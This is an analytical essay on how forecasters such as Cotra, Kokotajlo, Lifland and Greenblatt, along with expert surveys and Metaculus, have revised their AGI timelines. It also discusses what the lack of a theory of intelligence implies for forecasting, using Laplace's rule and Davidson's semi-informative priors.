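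By March she thought the forecast was much too low. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she explains that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she also looked at the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, more than twice the top of her January range.

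Starting from 12 hours and doubling every four months, the horizon reaches 68 hours after ten months, which is short of 100. Cotra went higher partly because long projects are easier to divide than short ones. A team can split a month-long project into parts, but can't share the work of fixing one bug, because each step depends on the last. Most projects that take years are collections of much shorter tasks. If AI agents can divide projects this way, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any size. She doubts this will fully work, since splitting up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

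The revision may have gone too far. When METR introduced its new task set in November, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, that is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess, though the new tasks are more open-ended than the ones she had in mind. Her January forecast of general progress has held up better. She expected the Epoch Capabilities Index to reach 169 by December, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by September.

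Cotra kept her 10% probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She counts research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. Other forecasters had told her in January that 10% seemed a bit high, and the new evidence made her comfortable with it again. She still thought AI systems had worse research judgement and less creativity than people, but she could no longer point to a solid trend that ruled out full automation within the year.

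### AI Futures

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland forecast several milestones, including an automated coder and AGI. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. They use AGI to mean a more capable AI, one at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

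*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists both men's median AGI forecasts since 2018. Both moved their medians a year and a half earlier in April 2026, and the last row below subtracts that amount.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
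| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's forecast moved from 2050 to 2030 during 2020 partly because the two dates refer to different events. Lifland and colleagues inferred the 2050 date from his earlier estimate of a 40% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. The 2030 date was his median for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. The reason for Lifland's early revisions is clearer. In July 2022 he moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 because he had badly underestimated progress on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test.

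Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts later during 2025. In February, Kokotajlo was convinced by an argument about the gap between test scores and real work, and suspected that a slowdown in pre-training had made him receptive to it. By November, he thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*. Lifland revised his forecast in July, partly because of corrections to the group's forecasting model.

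The group then built a new model. With Lifland's median inputs, it put a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than an automated coder, in December 2031. A version of the *AI 2027* model had put it in January 2027. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI Futures Model*, divide the five-year difference roughly like this:

| Change to the model | Delay |
| --- | --- |
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
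| Less speed-up from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the compute that experiments need | 1 year |

Much of this delay comes from correcting the old model rather than from new evidence about AI. The old model wrongly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find, and it left out the compute that experiments need. A bug also made it overestimate how much early AI systems would speed up research.

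The group reversed direction in April 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Newly measured models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

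A simple calculation shows how much this cut could matter. Suppose the best model has an 80% horizon of one hour, a working year is 2,000 hours, and the horizon doubles at a steady rate:

| Required 80% horizon | Wait if it doubles every 5.5 months | Wait if it doubles every 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 69 months | 50 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 60 months | 44 months |

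Together, the two changes save 25 months. The lower requirement accounts for six to nine of those, depending on which change we make first, and the faster doubling for the rest. In Kokotajlo's own model, each doubling tends to take less time than the one before, so removing the last doublings would save even less. Lifland's forecast also moved by about a year and a half, although the update doesn't list a cut to his requirement. So new evidence on the speed of progress probably matters more than cutting the requirement from three years to one.

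But the cut doesn't count as separate evidence, because Opus 4.6 added a point to the trend, helped to shorten the estimated doubling time, and also persuaded Kokotajlo to lower the bar. Lowering the bar is reasonable if the model was more useful in practice than its time horizon suggested, but it would be double counting if he was impressed mainly by the same abilities that had raised the horizon.

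The forecast depends much more on whether successive doublings keep getting faster. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this one input could move the AI Futures date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo found in December that steady doubling at the older rate would put his date in 2034, five years later than his main estimate. With steady doubling every four months, the forecast date was 2030.

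**The August update.** In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said that their dates had become slightly earlier. They also added a method that depends less on the time horizon, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them twice as fast, the gain over unaided work is 1. The group assumes that this gain doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's estimates were a present speed of 2 times, a doubling time of five months and a required speed of 20 times:

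months to wait = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

This gives a date of spring 2028. Raising the required speed to 32 times adds less than four months, so this forecast is less sensitive to the requirement than to the estimate of how much AI helps now. If AI makes programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, the wait is 44 months.

Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date for an automated coder from time horizons, programming speed and company revenue. This agreement should make him only a little more confident, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and already had a date in mind. The group concedes that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, though it tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

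The August forecasts also use a slightly different definition from earlier ones. They assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Some members of the group had already been assuming this, while others hadn't thought much about it. Differences between the April and August forecasts therefore reflect both new evidence and the clearer definition. By early October, AI Futures Project had published no further update to its dates.

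### A change of mood or new evidence?

Other forecasters followed a similar path. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, began 2025 with about a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. He lowered this to about 15% in Redwood's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), then raised it to a little under 30% in Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026).

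Greenblatt raised his estimate mainly because several models in a row had beaten his expectations and he had seen AI agents do months of programming work when they could easily check the results. On such work, an agent can write its own tests, run them, and keep correcting its mistakes. He had expected time horizons on these easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they seemed to be about 20 times as long. His estimate would have risen further, but he found that the agents' judgement was improving much more slowly.

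A commenter on the April update from Kokotajlo and colleagues questioned how much Greenblatt had revised his forecast. The commenter extended the trend to Opus 4.6 and found that AI would reliably complete month-long tasks only about six months sooner than Greenblatt had expected after GPT-5, yet his median for automating AI research had moved by about two years. Greenblatt replied that he now expected faster progress, more help from AI in research, and that each doubling would start getting easier sooner. So most of the revision depends on how he expects the trend to change, which is much harder to check than the trend so far.

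Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, shortened his forecast by about a year. He notes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that coding agents had suddenly become useful without any progress he could see on the supposed obstacles, such as continual learning. More training had made them reliable enough to finish long, well-specified tasks. This is good reason to doubt that automated coding needs those abilities, but only weak reason to doubt that AGI does. Wiblin describes an AI-run café that got its electricity and broadband connected but sometimes forgot to order food. He still considers the mid-2030s a real possibility.

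### Surveys and crowds

Single forecasters can explain their revisions, but they may be unusual. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without major disruption:

| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance |
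| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The forecast date hardly moved in six years, then moved by 13 years in a single year. New evidence is the obvious explanation, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. The change may also partly reflect who responded, because AI Impacts invited authors from more conferences in 2023 and most people it invited didn't reply.

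The wording of the question mattered more than the year of the survey. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the forecast was 2116, 69 years later than the forecast from the question about tasks. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. A forecaster who compared one survey's answer about tasks with another's answer about occupations would mistake the difference in wording for a large revision.

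The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked different questions about AGI. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records on other subjects) gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its standing panel of experts and superforecasters when most panellists would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as an AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

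The institute's report on that survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave an 80% chance. The experts' probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and their unconditional median is later than 2050. If the superforecasters also gave about 80%, their probability of AGI by 2047 was about 40%, roughly twice what the 2022 group had given for 2050. The forecasts clearly moved earlier, but the size of the shift is hard to judge because the question changed.

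On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved roughly a decade earlier in the spring of 2022, as several strong models came out. It later moved back, from about 2027 when checked in 2025 to August 2028 when checked in July 2026, while most individual forecasters were moving their dates earlier.

The most likely explanation is how the question resolves. A single system has to pass a particular kind of Turing test, score well on a set of language puzzles and the math section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. Frontier developers have little reason to run this exact combination of tests, and every month that nobody does pushes the date later, even if existing systems could pass most of them. The group of forecasters also changes as people join or stop updating their forecasts.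 Metaculus also has a harder AGI question, which had a median of October 2032 in July 2026. It requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car, so better programming agents may have little effect on the forecast.

### A test for good updating

Forecasters who change their minds often aren't necessarily bad at forecasting. They should worry if they could have predicted the change.

Suppose someone gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035. They expect next year's evidence to move them to either 60% or 20%, and consider both equally likely. Their average future forecast is 40%, so their present forecast is consistent. If they instead expect to move to 60% or stay at 40%, the average is 50%, and they should say 50% now. In general,

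present probability = average of possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each is

People often shorten this to the rule that nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. The rule works if moves up and down are about the same size. But a forecaster at 10% could coherently assign a nine-in-ten chance to falling to 5% and a one-in-ten chance to jumping to 55%. The predictable fall doesn't show bias, because the rare jump is large enough to offset it.

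A forecaster's median date can move later without any change of view. Suppose AGI has a 7% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. The median is then about nine and a half years away. If a year passes without AGI, the median is still nine and a half years away, so the forecast date has moved a year later. A slow drift to later dates is therefore normal, but a long run of moves to earlier dates suggests that the forecaster was reacting too little to the evidence.

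Lifland at first moved his forecast earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031. Kokotajlo moved his earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier twice. If coin flips had decided those ten moves, the direction would change this few times in about 9% of cases. That is weak evidence of slow updating, particularly since some of his early figures refer to different events. Kokotajlo's shift to later dates in 2025 was more than normal drift, because he moved by more than three years in one year.

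Clearer evidence comes from December 2025, when Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat earlier dates and expected his next update to go in that direction. By the rule above, he should have immediately moved his forecast by the average amount he expected to move it later. Instead, he kept his median and widened the range, partly to err on the side of caution. The following April, he moved his forecast about a year and a half earlier.

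Cotra's January forecast has a milder version of the same problem. She suspected that horizons had started doubling faster than twice a year, but she raised her estimate only from just under 20 hours to 24. Doubling every four months from Opus 4.5 would have given 39 hours. But a reader couldn't have corrected her forecasts by moving them all in one direction, because for 2025 she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and underestimated the revenue of AI companies.

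The Forecasting Research Institute's experts may fail the test as well. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If the experts accept this, they should correct for it now instead of waiting for the next set of results. Their AGI date may not be too late by the same amount, since benchmark scores may improve faster than the abilities AI still needs to reach AGI.

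Greenblatt's forecasts moved from 25% to 15% to nearly 30%, which is consistent with good calibration. If a calibrated forecaster starts at probability p, the squared changes in the forecast should add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the question resolves. Starting from 25%, that is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. Greenblatt's two changes add up to about 0.10² + 0.15², or 0.03, so he could move a good deal more before 2029 without appearing to overreact.

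Confidence doesn't have to rise steadily either. In a reply on its blog, AI Futures Project says its uncertainty should shrink on average as evidence comes in, but could grow if AGI starts to look further away, because the possible dates would then spread over more years.

The test is harder to apply to groups, because their membership can change. If newcomers who expect AGI in 2030 replace the half of a group that expects it in 2060, the median moves much earlier although nobody has changed their mind. AI Impacts and Metaculus both have changing samples.

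Forecasters also copy each other. Lifland's 2060 median in 2021 roughly matched one that Karnofsky had published, and he moved earlier in 2024 partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's reading of the data suggested that programming speed was doubling about every three and a half months, but he used five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt. Deferring to a better-informed colleague can improve a forecast, but if Greenblatt changes his mind and the other two follow, an observer may count one piece of evidence three times. Gradual copying also makes revisions predictable, because someone who sees the first forecaster move can guess which way the others will go.

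## What should a forecaster conclude from the lack of a theory?

People have drawn four conclusions about the date of AGI from the lack of a theory of intelligence: AGI must be far away, nobody can forecast it, the range of plausible dates should be wider, and forecasters can carry on much as before. The lack of a theory isn't enough to support the first two. Each of the last two is right for a different kind of forecast.

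### Is AGI far away because the science is missing?

In October 2022, a former AI researcher then working on applications argued that the chance of AGI by 2050 was below 1%. The writer gave three reasons. First, nobody knew how to give a network working memory, which the writer defined as recalling observations from before the latest training step. Second, few findings had lasted, except that simple networks improve with more data and compute. Researchers had repeatedly found that they could do without techniques they had treated as essential. Third, the only rigorous definition of AGI was uncomputable.

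The 1% estimate doesn't follow from these gaps. The writer calls the chance slim and then supposes that "slim" means 1%. This reminded one reader of a newspaper article that put aeroplanes at least a million years away.

The writer also borrows a warning from finance that a forecast that needs five things to go right, each with a 67% chance, has only a 13.5% chance of coming true. This is a good reason to distrust any single detailed story about how AGI will arrive, but AGI could arrive in more than one way. Four independent routes with a 13.5% chance each would give a 44% chance that at least one succeeds. Real routes share obstacles, so the true figure would be between 13.5% and 44%.

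The first gap is still partly open, because a released model's weights normally stay fixed, yet AI systems have become far more capable. This shows that a gap in the science can last for years without holding up most of the progress people expected it to block, though AGI may still need such memory.

A forum post from October 2025 put the chance of AGI within seven years even lower, at under 0.1%. Its writer thought that language models would never become AGI, and that no new approach could go from first idea to finished AGI in seven years. A critic replied that in 2018 hardly anyone had heard of the approach behind today's language models, and that a prediction that they would pass graduate exams in every field by 2025 would have sounded absurd. The writer answered that those seven years still hadn't produced AGI. That is a fair reason to think seven years may be too short, but the writer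 needed to show that it almost certainly is. One example of very fast progress makes such confidence hard to justify. The post also relied on the best systems scoring under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, but a commercial system soon reached 54%.

The better argument for late dates is that ambitious research usually takes a long time. In the 1980s, for example, Japan's government backed a project to build computers that could interpret incomplete instructions by drawing on stored knowledge, and it failed. A forecaster can use this kind of evidence but has to decide how much weight to give it.

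### Can anyone forecast a discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it is strongly influenced by the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict scientifically. Deutsch, whose philosophy owes a lot to Popper, explains that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable because anyone who knew the content of a future discovery would already have made it. If AGI depends on a discovery, it seems to follow that nobody can say when it will come.

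The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes how Popper explained scientists' ability to predict eclipses centuries ahead. Astronomers use a scientific law to make the conditional prediction that if the Sun, Earth and Moon are in certain positions now, there will be an eclipse on a certain date. They combine this with the observation that the bodies are in those positions. Popper thought such long-range predictions were possible only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. AI research is none of these, and the three-factor rule for dating AGI from compute lacks a conditional law that AGI will follow once compute reaches a given level.

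However, a forecaster can estimate when someone will make a discovery without knowing what it will be. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) cites an AI Impacts study which found that an unsolved notable mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year of research. Someone tracking 170 of them could expect about one to be settled each year, without knowing which one or how. There is no comparable set of AGIs to count, so any estimate for AGI has to be much rougher. But Popper's argument only rules out confident statements of what will happen, so a forecaster can still give a wide probability distribution.

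His argument also gives no support to late dates, but Deutsch is less neutral. In the 2012 essay published by the Oxford Martin School, he wrote that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he said in a talk that AGI is inevitable but very hard, that there is no sign of its being imminent, and that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. But if nobody can foresee the missing idea, we should expect no sign of it whether it is fifty years away or one, so the lack of signs is very weak evidence that AGI is far off.

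It is also hard to know what would count as a sign of progress towards AGI. In the forum discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a reader disputed Deutsch's claim that the field had made no progress, citing probabilistic models and some kinds of neural network. AlexNet appeared in the same year as Deutsch's essay and persuaded many researchers to return to neural networks, but people still disagree about whether it was a step towards AGI.

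### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, describes an experiment in which smoke entered a room while students filled out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets everyone leave without looking foolish. He expects signs that AGI is approaching, but none that will work like a fire alarm, because people will always be able to argue about what each advance means.

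Yudkowsky's main point for forecasters is that "decades away" often just means "I don't see how to do it", and people feel this way whether the event is fifty years off or two. To know that AGI is decades away, someone would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to find. He cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off and flew with him two years later. He also cites Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky recalls Fermi saying later that nuclear power would take fifty years, but admits that he lost the source.

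Wilbur Wright told the Wright story in a speech in Paris in 1908. He had made the remark after the disappointing glider tests of 1901, shortly before the brothers' wind-tunnel tests. The Fermi story comes from Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction. By his account, Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility and, when asked what that meant, said 10%. Within months, experiments by Fermi, Szilard and others showed that splitting a uranium nucleus releases more than one neutron on average, which a chain reaction requires.

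Both examples support Yudkowsky's claim that even leading experts can be badly wrong about what is a few years away. But in both, the experts had enough theory to know what to measure, and their view changed quickly once they had measured it. By late 1942 Fermi could calculate roughly how many layers of uranium and graphite his reactor would need. AI researchers have no measurement like that, so their uncertainty could last until much closer to the event.

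Yudkowsky chose cases in which the invention came sooner than predicted, but other predictions were too early. In 1950, Turing expected that by 2000 people would speak of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted, and Arthur C. Clarke expected a similar breakthrough by 2001. Together, these examples support a wider range of possible dates, both earlier and later. Yudkowsky accepts that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right.

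Yudkowsky's most useful test was a question he put to a panel of well-known AI researchers who agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. AI scored 50–60% on these, and the researcher was confident it wouldn't reach 80–90%. A few months later a new method reached 70%, so the prediction still held when Yudkowsky wrote about it, but by a smaller margin. Forecasters who can't say what AI will be unable to do in two years have little basis for ruling things out over twenty.

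Some of the essay's claims have held up poorly. Yudkowsky treated an AI that seems smart in conversation as more or less an AGI, and by that standard AGI arrived years ago. He also expected that saying AGI was ten years away would become respectable only very shortly before it arrived, but forecasters have been saying so openly since at least 2022. His prediction that people would keep disagreeing about the signs of AGI has held up better. When two technology executives declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, there was no general agreement that it had.

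A wider range affects the early dates as much as the late ones. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 12 years from now. One has a good theory and gives an 80% interval of 6 to 24 years. The other has none and gives 2.4 to 60 years. If both distributions have the same bell shape on a logarithmic scale, the results are:

| | With a good theory | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI within 3 years | 0.5% | 13% |
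| AGI within 12 years | 50% | 50% |
| AGI more than 50 years away | 0.4% | 13% |

The second forecaster has learned nothing to suggest that AGI is closer, yet has to assign about 26 times as much probability to its arrival in the next three years. Scott Alexander has criticised people who go from "nobody can predict this" to "so it will be fine", and treating an unknown date as a distant one is the same mistake. In Szilard's story, the physicist Isidor Rabi replied to Fermi that 10% isn't a remote possibility if it means we may die of it.

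### How far a trend can be extended

Forecasters who think the lack of a theory matters little can point to scaling laws and time horizons, trends that people have extrapolated successfully without knowing why they hold. Extrapolation works as long as whatever produces the trend continues, and nobody can check that without knowing what it is. Forecasters therefore have to decide how long to trust a trend based on its record alone.

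Pierre-Simon Laplace studied a similar problem. Suppose all you know about the sun is that it has risen on each of the last N days. If you began by treating every possible chance of a sunrise as equally likely, the chance that it will rise tomorrow is (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2), and the chance that it will rise on all of the next m days is

(N + 1) ÷ (N + m + 1)

METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially for about seven years. If we estimate the chance that this growth continues using Laplace's rule of succession, which considers only how long the trend has lasted, we get 89% for one more year, 62% for five and 29% for twenty. These estimates leave out everything else we know about AI, such as the fact that spending on larger computers can't grow faster than the economy forever. But they show why a forecaster can rely on a trend for a year or two and not for a generation.

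The lack of a theory therefore does little harm to forecasts of next year's test scores, but much more to forecasts of AGI, which usually depend on the trend lasting longer.

### Semi-informative priors

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compares waiting for AGI to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. This takes 20 rolls on average, and just before the 1 appears you still expect to need 20 more. That expectation is correct, because earlier rolls don't affect later ones. With AGI, though, nobody knows how many sides the die has, so each failed roll is slight evidence that it has many.

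To estimate how large that hint is, Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much research people have done and that it hasn't produced AGI. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, and as cheaply. Laplace's rule, applied to the 64 years of failure up to 2020, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule also gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

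Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a much smaller first-year chance, p. In the simplest version of his method, after n years of failure,

chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (1/p + n)

His central value for p is 1/300. After 70 years of failure, the chance for the next year is 1 ÷ (300 + 70), or 0.27%. The chance that all of the next ten years fail is

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379 = 97.4%

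which leaves 2.6% for AGI within ten years. Other values of p give very different answers:

| First-year chance (p) | Chance in the first ten years of research | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure greatly lower the estimate of someone who expected quick success, but barely change that of someone who always expected a long effort. So the failure so far isn't strong evidence that AGI is remote. Anyone who gets a very low estimate from this method must have started with a very low p.

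We can use this to check the essay that put AGI by 2050 below 1%. To get that figure from the method in 2022, p has to be about 1/2,700, which means someone in 1956 would have had to give even odds that AGI would take more than 2,700 years of research. Davidson thinks a value below 1/3,000 would be hard to justify, so the essay is close to the limit of what he finds reasonable. Its author could reply that the 1% also rests on the state of AI in 2022, which the method ignores.

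Davidson estimates p from the records of comparable efforts. He lists 11 major successes in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years, and adjusts for the failures the list leaves out. This gives him a 25% chance of success within a century, or p = 1/300. He gets about 1/170 from mathematical conjectures and less than 1/130 from the rarity of inventions that transformed work and society. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and considers anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable.

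Davidson counts the failed trials at building AGI in three ways. A trial can be a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total research done so far, or a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run. Research and compute have both been growing fast, so counting by either gives more trials per year than if each year is one trial. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years, 8% with research effort and 15% with compute. He averaged over these, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and settled on 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

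Compute gives the most striking results. Davidson starts the count with what a dollar would buy in 1956, which by his figures was about 650,000 operations. Grok 4's training used about 21 orders of magnitude more. In one of his versions, a person starting from 1956 gives even odds that AGI will arrive by the time a training run reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, about the computation in a human upbringing, which is 18 orders of magnitude above the starting point. After 21 orders of failure, the chance that AGI arrives within the next k orders is

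k ÷ (18 + 21 + k)

If compute grows fivefold a year for ten years, it increases by seven orders of magnitude, which gives a 15% chance of AGI, nearly six times the chance from counting calendar years. Part of the difference comes from a more optimistic starting point, and part from counting compute instead of years. Nobody can say which way of counting is right without knowing whether AGI mainly needs time, people or machines, which is one of the things we could learn from a theory.

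Some of Davidson's trials have also gone by faster than he expected. In his cautious scenario, the largest training run grows about 2,200-fold between 2020 and 2036. Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3, so developers had nearly matched that growth by 2025.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that the method treats AI research as a series of trials that each succeed or fail. A commenter on the forum version of that explainer calls this useless, because there was no clear "first trial" and no sensible way to give it a probability. Davidson answers the first objection by showing that a forecaster can get the same results without trials, by directly stating how likely AGI is to need each possible amount of time, research or compute. But the forecaster still has to choose those probabilities, and the only evidence for them is the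 same weak evidence used to choose p.

Even if AGI needs several ideas, that isn't enough to show it is far off unless we also know how many of them remain. To test the objection that needing several ideas makes AGI less likely, Davidson required separate ingredients, each with its own unknown difficulty, while keeping the chance of AGI in the first century of research at 25%. The chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one ingredient to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. It rose because needing many ingredients makes success in the early decades very unlikely, so more of the 25% falls later, and because the method doesn't assume how many ingredients are still missing. Someone who thinks the extra ingredients also lower the 25% would get a smaller rise or a fall.

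The method's most serious limitation is that it leaves out what AI systems can do. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. For 2026, it may make them too low. Suppose, for illustration, that systems as capable as today's are 20 times as likely to exist in a world where AGI is less than ten years away as in a world where it isn't. The 2.6% would then become 35%. If they were only three times as likely, it would become 7%. Most of the disagreement between forecasters is about that multiplier, and without a theory they have to estimate it by intuition.

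### Combining two hypotheses

Forecasters can make that judgement more explicit by splitting it in two. In this example all the numbers are invented. A forecaster gives a 60% chance that scaling up present methods, with ordinary engineering, is enough for AGI, and thinks that if so there is a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2032. The other 40% goes to the possibility that AGI needs a new idea, in which case the chance by then is 10%. The total is

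0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40

The 10% is fairly generous, because Davidson's calendar-year method with p = 1/300 gives 1.6% for six years. The compute version above gives about 10% if compute keeps growing fivefold a year, so the forecaster is in effect assuming, as Moravec did, that bigger computers help people find ideas.

A complete theory would tell the forecaster which hypothesis is true, and the forecast would move to 60% or to 10%. From where the forecaster stands now, the average of those outcomes is still 40%. Lacking the theory therefore doesn't push the probability up or down. It keeps the forecaster away from both of the more confident answers, and it means that people with different hunches about scaling can reasonably disagree by a lot:

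| Chance that scaling is enough | Chance of AGI by the end of 2032 |
| --- | --- |
| 30% | 25% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 55% |

New evidence should change the weights only if one hypothesis predicts it better than the other. Higher scores in mathematics and programming should change them little, since many people who think an idea is missing also expect those scores to rise. A larger model, trained in a familiar way, that could keep learning on the job would be much stronger evidence, because that is one of the abilities scaling supposedly can't supply. If such a result is three times as likely when scaling is enough as when an idea is missing, it raises the weight on scaling from 60% to 82% and the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 to 51%. A tenfold increase in training compute that improves only work a computer can check might be evidence against scaling.

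If 2032 ends without AGI, a forecaster should lower the weight on the scaling hypothesis from 60% to 40%, because AGI by then was much more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternatives.

The forecaster also has to decide in advance what counts as a new idea. Reasoning models, for example, could count as one or as more training of a familiar kind. A forecaster who classifies each advance only after it succeeds can make it fit the view they already hold, whether that is that scaling is enough or that new ideas are needed, and will never find evidence against it.

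### Could AI find the missing idea?

AI systems that help with research could connect the two hypotheses. Even if scaling doesn't produce AGI directly, it might produce a system that finds what's missing.

A forecaster could start from METR's estimate that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. If the search for a new idea also went twice as fast, the 10% in the example above would become 19% and the total would rise from 40% to 44%. The change is small because most of the 40% comes from the hypothesis that no new idea is needed. It would be larger for someone who gives scaling less weight, or who looks further ahead than 2032.

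Even 19% may be too high, because ideas tend to get harder to find. Davidson therefore counts each 1% increase in total research as one trial, so every trial takes more work than the last. Suppose the research done so far grows by 11% a year, which is how fast the number of AI papers grew over two decades, and AI then permanently doubles everyone's output. Over the next six years, the field would make slightly less than ten years' worth of ordinary progress, rather than twelve. It would never get more than about six and a half years ahead of where it would have been without the doubling. AI's contribution would have to keep growing to speed up the search permanently.

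Speeding up one part of research also leaves the other parts as slow as before. If coding and running experiments takes 70% of researchers' time and AI makes that part ten times as fast, research as a whole goes only 2.7 times as fast. Even if that part took no time, research would go only 3.3 times as fast, because people would still have to decide what to try and what the results mean. AI has looked weakest at those parts on METR's tasks. METR's estimate for Anthropic also covers only well-specified tests, so it may not apply to the search for an idea that nobody can specify yet.

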